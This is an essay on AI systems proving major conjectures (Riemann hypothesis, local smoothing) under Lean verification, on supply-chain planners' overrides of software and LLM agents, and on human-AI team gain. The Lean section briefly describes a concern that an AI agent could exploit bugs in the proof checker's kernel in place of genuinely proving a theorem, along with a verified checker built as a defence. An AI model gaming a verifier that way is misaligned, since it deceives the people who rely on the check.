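On 18 October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than the worst case. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025.

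*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key to the new proof was an auxiliary equation the model constructed. OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. It consulted outside experts only after that, to ask how other mathematicians should receive the result. They advised OpenAI to publish the proof immediately.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to understand them. The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead the effort to study and explain the disproof. All of these roles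 require skill, but they begin after the discovery has been made.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result is also the strongest case for a human role in discovery. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper.

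Alpöge had hoped since student days to work on the problem, and came to it with a plan. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, counts points by building a function that vanishes several times at each of them. The function's degree limits how many times it can vanish, which in turn limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times, so mathematicians could not simply copy the argument.

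Alpöge worked out with Claude how part of this might carry over in a toy case, then guided the work to a setting where the same trick might apply to the primes. Claude then took the lead and proposed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Each lift would imitate one more vanishing. A sum over the numbers up to *X* would need √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge had little experience with some of the mathematics and described Claude as the expert in those parts. The work took about six weeks.

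Checking took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certify both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), where dozens of people report that they compiled the files successfully. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and a second program accepted the nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas that the main theorems depend on. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, so people had delegated some of the checking too.

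Explaining the proof has gone much more slowly. Alpöge tried generating a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he decided to release only the Lean files. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It passed every check and is far easier to study because it is so much shorter, but it is still code written for a machine to verify.

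| Result | Idea | Checking | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October release | Model, using published methods | Lean for some papers, people for others | Largely left to mathematicians |
| Local smoothing | Model | Lean | Left to mathematicians |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | Lean, with people running the tools | Unfinished |

In all three cases the problems themselves came from people, who had posed them before the machine started.

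### Why a checkable proof is easy to delegate

OpenAI's model produced a result on only 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems it attempted. Such a model can still be useful because a failed proof wastes only computing time, provided that someone or something can tell it from a successful one. A company could hardly use a supply-chain planner with the same failure rate, because each failure might leave customers without bicycles.

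Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result in the October release used between 100 and 1,000 dollars of computing. If every attempt cost as much, the whole set cost between 400,000 and 4 million dollars, or about 1,100 to 11,000 dollars for each problem with a result. A mathematician's annual salary is much higher than that cost per problem, and many of these problems had remained unsolved after decades of work.

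Narayanan rests much of the case for human work on the need to supervise agents that fail unpredictably. That need matters less in theorem proving, because Lean can check every proof, even one from an unreliable agent. A checker also helps developers train models, since it can accept or reject millions of attempts without a person reading any of them. Mathematicians can also rely on a result from a prover they have never heard of because, as Tao observes, the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

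Lean cannot fully explain the speed. Leech and colleagues found that only 42 per cent of the October results had a complete Lean proof, and the model wrote the local smoothing proof in ordinary mathematical language before OpenAI had a Lean version. Models had clearly learned to find ideas as well as to satisfy a checker. Lean may have had a larger effect on trust, because it let mathematicians accept the Riemann proof within a day, even though its 17 million lines were too many for people to referee carefully.

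The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that in 2026 dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to lead people in doing the same job, said the result revealed nothing about mathematics because mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s.

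### What Lean's check leaves open

Lean gives near-certainty that a statement follows from the axioms, but the statement itself may be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The code looks right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

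If a mistake in stating a theorem in Lean made it impossible to prove, the mistake would come to light because nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited Fermat's Last Theorem to exponents greater than 3 and less than 4, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because no whole number lies between 3 and 4.

A specialist can check a short statement by reading it. The Riemann hypothesis was especially easy because its statement had been in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it, long before Alpöge released the proof. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Other theorems rely on definitions that Mathlib lacks. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Understanding its statement requires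 about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had found nobody who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem from them, since a mistake would probably have made the theorem false.

A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena found about 38 in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have been misled.

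Lean's own code can contain mistakes as well. During 2026, AI systems found several bugs in its kernel, the small core that has to accept every proof. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had seen no agent try this without instructions. Breitner spent part of his leave building a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It was ready just in time for the Riemann proof. Running several independent checkers adds protection, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

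Delegation therefore gave people some new work, much as it did for the successors to de Prony's calculators. They vet definitions, compare statements and build checkers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) want this work done carefully because they fear that rushing to formalise everything would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. But programs already compare statements automatically, and once people have vetted a definition in Mathlib, they don't have to vet it again for the next theorem.

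A Lean check cannot provide an explanation. It can show a mathematician that every step in the Riemann proof is valid, but not which of the 17 million lines contain the idea. How serious this is depends on what mathematics is for. Anyone who shares Thurston's aim of human understanding will think much of the work is still to come. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values above all the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science, and a formal proof supplies both.

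### Tao's congress essay

Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, dated 18 August, is based on a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao sets aside the question of what AI can do. He asks readers to suppose that it will soon do a reasonable share of research-level tasks, and then to say what they want from mathematics.

Mathematicians have many goals, such as solving problems, developing theories and training students. In the past, progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Somebody who solved a hard problem often invented a technique that others learned and that later appeared in textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore reward solved problems and expect the other goals to advance too. Tao expects AI to break this link, and invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. AI companies have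 a strong incentive to produce solutions that make headlines, whether or not anyone learns from them.

Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and incorporating it into the standard theory of the subject, often in a simpler and more general form. AI has accelerated the first two stages most. If nothing else changes, proofs will accumulate faster than people can read them, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce, and may work badly when proofs are abundant.

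Clear writing may not solve the problem. AI-written papers often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the new ones, and Tao thinks that even a more polished style would have a drawback, because a perfectly smooth proof might teach readers less. In a human paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers that the author found something difficult. As a student, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, writing angry notes in the margins, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

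In the essay, Tao warned of a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and one appeared three months later. The essay's claim that AI will help least with the last stage, absorbing results into the standard theory, is less certain. That stage includes finding a shorter and better-organised proof, and Sernau and colleagues made a large start on this with Claude in five days. They have not shown which parts of the argument belong in a textbook or how it connects to other fields. Tao's stronger point is that a community of people must accept a result, so no author or tool can complete this stage alone. This gives people a role in deciding what becomes standard mathematics, but it does not show that machines need them to discover more.

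### What would show that people still matter to discovery

The number of mathematicians involved in a result is poor evidence of how much people contributed, since someone can choose a famous problem, run the machine and announce the result without adding any mathematical ideas. A better test is to run the same machine with and without a mathematician's ideas and compare what it finds.

Researchers could run one such experiment on the Riemann proof. They could take a model trained before 20 November, which would not have seen the proof, and run it many times on the problem alone, then again with Alpöge's starting analogy and the same amount of computing. If only the runs with the analogy succeeded, a human idea would have made the difference. If both sets did equally well, Alpöge's guidance may not have been necessary. OpenAI's model, working without Alpöge, had reached ⅞ by early October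 but not ½. This is consistent with a human contribution, but the two companies used different models and probably very different amounts of computing.

A single theorem could not show whether a specialist improves on what a model can do alone. A better test would randomly assign a few hundred open problems, half to a model alone and half to the same model working with a specialist. Researchers would record every message from the specialist and publish the failures along with the successes. First Proof already has some of what this test needs, including unpublished problems and expert referees, but it tests only machines working alone. The result would probably vary by field. A specialist might help most where little has been published and much of what experts know is unwritten.

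Explaining a proof could also lead to further theorems. To test this, researchers could give one group of models the 76,000-line Lean proof and another group an account written by people who had understood it. If the second group extended the method further, human understanding would contribute something to research that machines could not yet supply themselves. The extended Riemann hypothesis would be a natural test case, since Alpöge expects the argument to reach this still more general statement.

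## Supply-chain management: what is automated and when planners' overrides help

Software was calculating how much shops should order long before any program proved an open conjecture, but people still make the final decision on many of those orders. An override is a person's change to a forecast, order or plan that a computer has proposed. Researchers have compared overrides with the computer's proposals since at least the 1980s, so the evidence about what people add is more direct in supply-chain management than in mathematics.

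### One ordering problem

A shop has one chance to order an item for the season. Each unit costs 4 and sells for 10, and the shop sells any leftovers for 2. Demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so it falls between 80 and 120 in about two seasons out of three.

If the shop orders one unit too few, it misses a profit of 6. If it orders one too many, it loses 2. Let *F*(*Q*) be the probability that demand is no higher than the order *Q*. One more unit then gains 6 with probability 1 − *F*(*Q*) and loses 2 with probability *F*(*Q*), so the shop should keep adding units until the two balance:

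6 × (1 − *F*(*Q*)) = 2 × *F*(*Q*), which gives *F*(*Q*) = 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75

The best order therefore covers demand with probability 0.75. On a normal curve, that is about 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, or about 113 units. The shop earns 549 on average if it orders 113, and 536 if it orders the expected demand of 100.

All of this is formal, and a computer can repeat it for 20,000 items in seconds. A planner who raises the order to 126 because empty shelves look bad gives up about 8 of the 549. But 126 is the right order if customers who find the shelf empty take later business elsewhere, and the shop therefore puts the full cost of a missed sale at 18 instead of 6. The computer needs that figure before it starts, and choosing it is judgement in the sense of valuing outcomes.

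### When a trade route closes

Now suppose the sea route from the supplier closes just before the shop orders. Air freight raises the unit cost from 4 to 7. The shop then loses only 3 on each missed sale and 5 on each leftover unit, so it should order enough to cover demand with probability 3/8, which is about 94 units.

The demand figures may be wrong too, since they come from seasons when rival shops had stock. If the rivals run out, average demand might rise to 140 with a standard deviation of 50, and the best order would be 124. Leftover stock might sell for more than 2 while the item is scarce, or for less if every delayed container arrives in the same week.

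The calculation also assumes that the goods arrive. If there is a 40 per cent chance that they won't, and the shop pays only on delivery, the best order size stays the same, because a lost shipment earns nothing and costs the shop nothing, whatever its size. The manager's main problem is whether to find a second supplier, which the formula doesn't address.

The formula still works after the closure, but it needs new inputs, and past sales are a poor guide to them. Finding those inputs takes judgement, in the sense of handling cases the rules do not cover. A language model can also do this by reading the shipping news and suggesting a new demand forecast. Studies of overrides can show whether people do it better.

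### Planners' changes to demand forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' overrides made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy, while smaller ones often reduced it.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, describes how the overrides were made. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. Software projected future sales from past sales, and then forecasting, marketing, sales and production staff met to decide whether to change the forecast. The manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts. The retailer changed 14 per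 cent for one group of products and 8 per cent for another.

| Planners' change | Average error of the software's forecast | Average error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Part of the contrast between raised and lowered forecasts comes from how error is measured. It is a percentage of actual sales, so a forecast can be too high by several hundred per cent but never too low by more than 100. At the manufacturers, a few very bad increases also accounted for much of the added error, while the median error on raised forecasts fell from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent. But planners also misjudged the direction more often when they raised a forecast. At the retailer, 51 per cent of increases were in the wrong direction,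 compared with 21 per cent of cuts. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism, which is plausible because the people who plan the promotions attend the forecasting meeting.

Large changes probably did better because planners made them when they knew something definite, such as the date of a promotion. Planners may have made small changes because the software's forecast felt slightly off. The software was also a weak benchmark. At the retailer, assuming that next week's sales would equal last week's gave a lower average error than either the software or the planners.

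### Store managers, merchants and packers

An override can also account for something the software leaves out. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 combinations of item and store at five supermarkets. Store managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones to account for the cost of handling goods in the store, which the software ignored.

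The managers' changes had improved on the first program's decisions, but Van Donselaar and colleagues then showed that the company could automate what the managers knew. Their method learned from those changes and outperformed the managers by spreading the workload more evenly with a similar amount of stock.

Some overrides look more like habit. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk about another field experiment, described store managers who kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing.

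Companies usually want profit, and accuracy is only a proxy for it. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of car parts, where merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. Overrides raised profit on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it on mature and declining ones. A merchant's knowledge of how many cars will soon need a part might help when the part is new and has little sales history, but it adds much less after ten years of sales.

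Other retail studies differ on when human involvement helps. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a large retailer whose managers improved forecasts when data were scarce or uncertainty was high, but made them worse when they gave in to pressure from stakeholders. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, compared three degrees of human involvement on about 1,888 retail items. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that people improved accuracy in more stable settings with long horizons. The findings may be compatible, because software lacks relevant data for both new products and distant forecasts. But a company would need a more precise criterion than "uncertainty" to decide when its planners should step in.

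In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that the departures increased packing time. Some packers departed because they had information the algorithm lacked and a better solution, and others because the instruction was complicated to follow.

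Sun and colleagues then redesigned the algorithm to anticipate these departures and randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. For the packages they targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8 per cent of the time with the new version, compared with 29.5 per cent with the old, and average packing time was 4.5 per cent lower. As in the supermarkets, the company learned from the overrides how to improve its software, and packers then had less reason to override it.

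### Do people still improve on language models?

Most of the software in these studies could only calculate from a company's records, whereas a language model can also use knowledge about the product and the season. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people still add anything. In a pre-registered classroom experiment, 69 participants each managed the stock of three products in a game based on real demand data, where a higher score means more profit. The game's ordering rule balances missed sales against leftovers in the same way as the calculation above, and also allows for delivery times.

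| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The rule alone | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the rule's advice | 0.466 |
| A language model that saw the rule's advice | 0.482 |
| The same model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw the advice of both | 0.534 |

People who made the final ordering decisions earned about a tenth more than the model did alone. They did especially well when shipments went missing. The ordering rule kept counting a lost shipment as stock on its way, so it ordered too little. The model sometimes missed this, and people corrected it. They also ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached.

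Baek and colleagues conclude that people improved on the model by the same kind of reasoning that let the model improve on the rule. People and the model made different mistakes. This human advantage may not last, because a better model should also notice a lost shipment. The study used fast, inexpensive models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and developers have since released much stronger ones. But the game gave people no private information, whereas a real planner may have just spoken to the supplier.

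Developers are already using software to override forecasts. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) gives a language-model agent the planner's job of revising a statistical forecast and requires evidence for each change. The Chinese retailer JD.com went further in September 2025, when it used a new model to generate replenishment orders for selected products for 30 days. But *ORPR* (2025) reports that managers gave priority to products where people rarely intervened. This made the comparison between two algorithms cleaner, but the experiment did not test the value of overrides.

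### Agents in the beer game

An agent that runs a whole supply chain has to deal with other agents' orders as well as its own. The usual test is the beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next one up the chain. Shipments typically take two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and everyone pays for excess stock and unfilled orders. Players often forget the beer already on its way and order too much. A small change in customer demand then becomes a huge swing in orders at the factory, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

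In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a language model in each of the four positions and compared the results with those of more than 100 students. The best set-up, which used the small model Qwen-3 4B, reduced total costs by up to 80 per cent.

Costs varied widely between runs. Over 30 games with identical customer demand, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but once reached 8,644. Orders varied more from run to run at the factory than at the retailer, and more as the weeks went by. This pattern, which Long and colleagues call "agent bullwhip", persisted even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't eliminate it, because a model with a poor method of managing stock repeats the same mistakes.

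A spending limit prevented panic orders and cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 per cent. Extra training on simulated supply chains helped more, reducing Qwen's average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its worst result from 2,847 to 1,353. The simulator scored each attempt automatically, much as Lean checks proofs. However, the training pooled experience from all four positions. When each position learned separately from its own costs, the agents failed to coordinate in the same way. Independent companies seldom show one another their costs, so this training may be hard to apply outside a single firm.

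Newer models' orders can still vary widely. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) ran a similar four-company game in November with three small models, including GPT-6 Luna. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times under a textbook ordering rule. The agents often ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order, although the game offered no bulk discount.

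Amar's most useful result came from repeating the same games. In one game, the variance of the factory's orders was 6.9 times that of customer demand on the first run and 113.4 times on the second. Some of the failures in the first round were technical. One model returned no answer to 22 of its 288 calls, and the software recorded each as a decision to order nothing. The pilot used only three demand patterns and set the models to low reasoning effort, so it is weak evidence about the strongest agents, but it shows that a single trial run could easily mislead a company.

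Language models also share some human weaknesses. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites evidence that they fail to count all the goods already on the way. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), GPT-4o tended to move its next order towards the latest demand, and in one setting it did so after every large error. People mostly left their orders alone. Moving the order would be a mistake in the ordering problem above, where the best order is still 113 after a season in which customers wanted 140, provided the distribution of demand hasn't changed.

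### What companies have deployed

According to Shurrab and Jonsson's *Augmentation or overwhelm* (2026), Amazon uses Chronos, a forecasting model with the same kind of architecture as a language model. Colgate-Palmolive uses language models to detect changes in demand. To find out what happens to planners at such companies, Shurrab and Jonsson compared job advertisements from Amazon, Colgate-Palmolive, Tesla and The Warehouse Group with advertisements for similar jobs at companies that didn't use generative AI. They also interviewed four senior managers.

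The companies without generative AI mostly wanted what Shurrab and Jonsson call a "process guardian", who carries out set procedures, while the adopters wanted a "supply chain architect", who coordinates planning across several AI systems. The adopters' planners gained authority, but it became harder to say which decisions were theirs. Shurrab and Jonsson also warn that planners can end up checking the AI's work on top of all their old tasks.

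One study compares Tesla's demand planners with those of Bugatti Rimac, which makes a small number of very expensive cars. The companies differ in other ways too. The comparison is useful evidence about what employers want, but not about whether the planners improve the results.

### Gartner's forecasts and the case for computers at the centre

Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies, expects planners to remain in charge of most decisions. *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that by 2030 only 5 per cent of organisations automating some of their planning will make at least 10 per cent of planning decisions autonomously. Gartner attributes the slow growth to the need for human oversight, poor data and unprepared organisations. Lack of spending is not the obstacle, since 83 per cent of the large organisations in its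 survey of 243 senior leaders had spent at least 3 million dollars on automating planning.

The firm's other forecasts are much bolder. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would resolve 60 per cent of supply-chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 60 per cent of enterprises using supply-chain software would adopt its AI agent features by 2030, up from 5 per cent in 2025. The April figure fits the cautious forecast, since a company can adopt a feature and hardly use it. The March figure is harder to reconcile with it, unless most of the disruptions are minor, such as a late lorry. Gartner can profit whichever forecast is right, because companies pay for advice both on buying AI and on preparing for it.

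The cautious forecast depends heavily on what counts as a planning decision. If a retailer's software places 50,000 order lines a week and people make 200 larger choices, computers make 99.6 per cent of the decisions when each order line counts as one, but none when only the larger choices count.

Lokad, which sells software that makes such decisions, thinks computers should already have the central role. It argues that a modern supply chain involves too many small bets on how much to buy and where to send it for any team to review well. In its view, people should decide which options the software may consider and how much a shortage costs, make sure the data still mean what they used to, and change the assumptions when conditions change. After the trade route closes, a planner would raise the freight cost once and let the software recalculate every order.

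Lokad's best argument is that planners should correct the software's faulty assumptions instead of individual orders. Planners who correct orders one by one may catch individual mistakes, but they rarely have time to notice that the program underestimates the cost of shortages everywhere. Correcting that assumption would fix thousands of orders at once. The supermarket and warehouse studies support this, since in both, researchers improved the software by studying what people changed.

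In the classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, people who only guided the model every four periods did no better than the model alone, while people who approved each order did considerably better. The experiment was a game with one product at a time, and nobody could review 20,000 products so closely. Still, a company that moves its planners from working on orders to working on assumptions may lose some of the value they added.

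Other software companies describe a similar division of work. In an interview reported by Wilson (2026) in *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work*, Blue Yonder's chief executive said that operators will set objectives and limits and manage the agents. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, want agents to learn from the people who approve their proposals. The company would thereby record what dispatchers and buyers know, and let the agents do more over time. Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software. If this approach succeeded, planners would be training agents to take over their routine decisions.

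In *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era*, Hosseini Dolatabad argues that managers must choose the objectives and provide context missing from the data. The article was published by INFORMS, a professional association for operations research with no software to sell. In one example, a fast-fashion company that responds quickly to demand may have fewer unsold garments in its shops but waste more fabric and half-finished stock further up the chain. Software that counted only the unsold garments would report an improvement. This is a good argument for having a person set the objectives, although it doesn't show that a person must approve each order.

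### Why this work moved more slowly than proof

Developers can train a model on the methods mathematicians publish, but much of what a supply-chain planner knows never reaches a database. A buyer may have heard on the phone that a supplier is short of cash, or may remember that it always delivers a week later than promised. An agent can't use this information until someone writes it down, and suppliers may have reasons to keep it private. Agents that read emails and join calls could collect more of it, so this should become less of an obstacle.

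The results of an order also arrive later than Lean's check of a proof, and they are hard to interpret. In the ordering problem, an order of 113 earns the most on average because its gains in good seasons are larger. But an order of 100 earns more than 113 in about 56 seasons out of 100, because demand is often too low to sell the extra units. A manager who trusted experience might therefore choose the wrong number for years. Selling out makes this worse, because the shop never learns how many more customers wanted the item.

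The best order depends on what other companies do, whereas a lemma stays true however many people try to prove it. If a hundred firms react to the closed route by booking the same air freight, the price rises above the 7 that each assumed. Gieger and Metzger warn that autonomous systems with similar data and similar logic could make this worse by all turning to the same suppliers. A simulator can include rivals, but somebody has to guess how they will behave.

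Supply-chain mistakes also do far more harm than a failed proof. If an agent adds a zero and orders 1,130 units, the shop loses about 1,460 in a season when it should have earned 549, and it can't cancel the order once the supplier has shipped it. Gartner says in IT Supply Chain's *Gartner Says Chief Supply Chain Officers Must Shift* that moving physical goods makes autonomy harder than in other parts of a business, because disruptions spread quickly from one place to the next.

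These obstacles mainly make it hard to find out whether people or computers decide better, and a careful company will keep a person in place until it knows. The obstacles don't show that people are better. Late feedback hampers planners too, and the studies of forecasts found that they repeated their mistakes. Among the manufacturers, a third of the changes that followed an override in the wrong direction also went in the wrong direction.

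### A trial of overrides

Gartner (2025) advises companies to fully automate only those planning tasks where people add little. A company can't identify those tasks by counting overrides. Hosseini Dolatabad points out that employees may follow an algorithm because disagreeing feels professionally risky, so a planner who makes no changes may still know something useful. Comparing changed orders with untouched ones doesn't work either, because planners may step in mainly when a case is difficult. *Phorecaster365* (2026) raises this problem about forecasts.

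A company could test whether planners' overrides help by dividing its products at random into two groups. One of the strongest current agents would propose every order, and planners would enter any override, with a reason, before the outcome was known. The company would carry out the overrides in one group and keep the agent's orders in the other, without telling the planners which products were in which group. Both groups would then include the difficult cases in which planners wanted to intervene. The company would randomize products rather than individual orders because this week's order affects next week's stock.

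The company should compare profit, taking into account lost sales, handling costs and the planners' time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between ordering 100 and 113 in the example, it would need about 1,150 independent orders in each group, and more in practice because sales of different products rise and fall together. A large retailer has enough orders for this. The online fashion company Zalando has already allowed such research on prices. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments there to measure how managers' overrides of its pricing algorithms affected commercial performance.

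For a third group of products, the agent would read the planner's reason for changing an order and then set the final order itself, to show what kind of contribution planners make. If the agent's final order earned as much as the planner's, the planner was supplying information, which the company might learn to collect another way. If the planner's order still earned more, people would be handling unusual cases better than the agent even with the same information. If neither order beat the agent's first proposal, overrides would no longer be worth the time. Planners who changed an order for a reason other than profit, such as fairness to a supplier, would have to say so at the start, and the company would judge those cases separately.

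A one-year trial at one company might not include a rare disruption, such as a closed trade route. Each override could be worth the most during these disruptions, but to learn about them, several companies would need to run the trial for years and pool their results.

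## When a person and a machine together beat the machine alone

A planner who overrides a forecast is one half of a team, and the other half is the software. The team gain is the amount by which a person and a machine together outperform the better of the two alone:

team gain = team's score − the higher of the person's score and the machine's score

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows why the second half of the formula matters. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with an AI's advice. But the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, so the team gain was minus 4 points. When the same researchers asked people to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together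 90 per cent, a team gain of 9 points.

If the researchers had not tested the AI alone, teamwork would have looked successful in both tasks. Many studies, including some very good ones, leave out that test.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent (ecancer, 2026).

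The trial provides strong evidence for using AI in screening. But it had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show whether involving radiologists made the readings more or less accurate than the software's own. Researchers had an obvious ethical reason to leave that group out. They could still run the software on the stored scans and compare its answers with later diagnoses, although for women who weren't called back, they would have to wait to see whether cancer appeared.

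### How good advice can be wasted

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how a person with an excellent adviser can do worse than the adviser. In the model, a person and an AI each have a set of clues for estimating an unknown quantity, such as next spring's demand for bicycles. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

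The person in the model knows how accurate the AI is but treats its estimate as independent of their own. If the same sales report raised both estimates, the person takes the agreement as confirmation and counts the report twice. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect.

Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the precision of the person's clues and *m* that of the machine's. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it rises as clues accumulate. The average squared errors are then:

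- person alone: 1 / (*p* + *h*)
- machine alone: 1 / (*p* + *m*)
- person advised by the machine: 1/*T* + 2λ*m*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *m*

The term with λ is the cost of the overlap. Setting the advised person's error equal to the unaided person's gives the threshold at which AI starts to help:

*m* = (*p* + *h*)(2λ − 1)

Setting it equal to the machine's error gives the threshold above which it is better to bypass the person:

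*m* = [*h* − 2λ*p* + √((*h* − 2λ*p*)² + 8λ*h*(*p* + *h*))] / 4λ

Suppose a planner at the bicycle maker has 50 clues, all equally informative, and general knowledge of the market is worth another 50. The planner already has six in ten of the program's clues, so λ is 0.6. The table gives the average squared error, scaled so that a forecast made without any clues has an error of 100.

| Program's clues | Planner alone | Program alone | Planner who double-counts | Planner who allows for the overlap |
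|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 50.4 | 49.2 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 44.4 |
| 75 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 39.7 |

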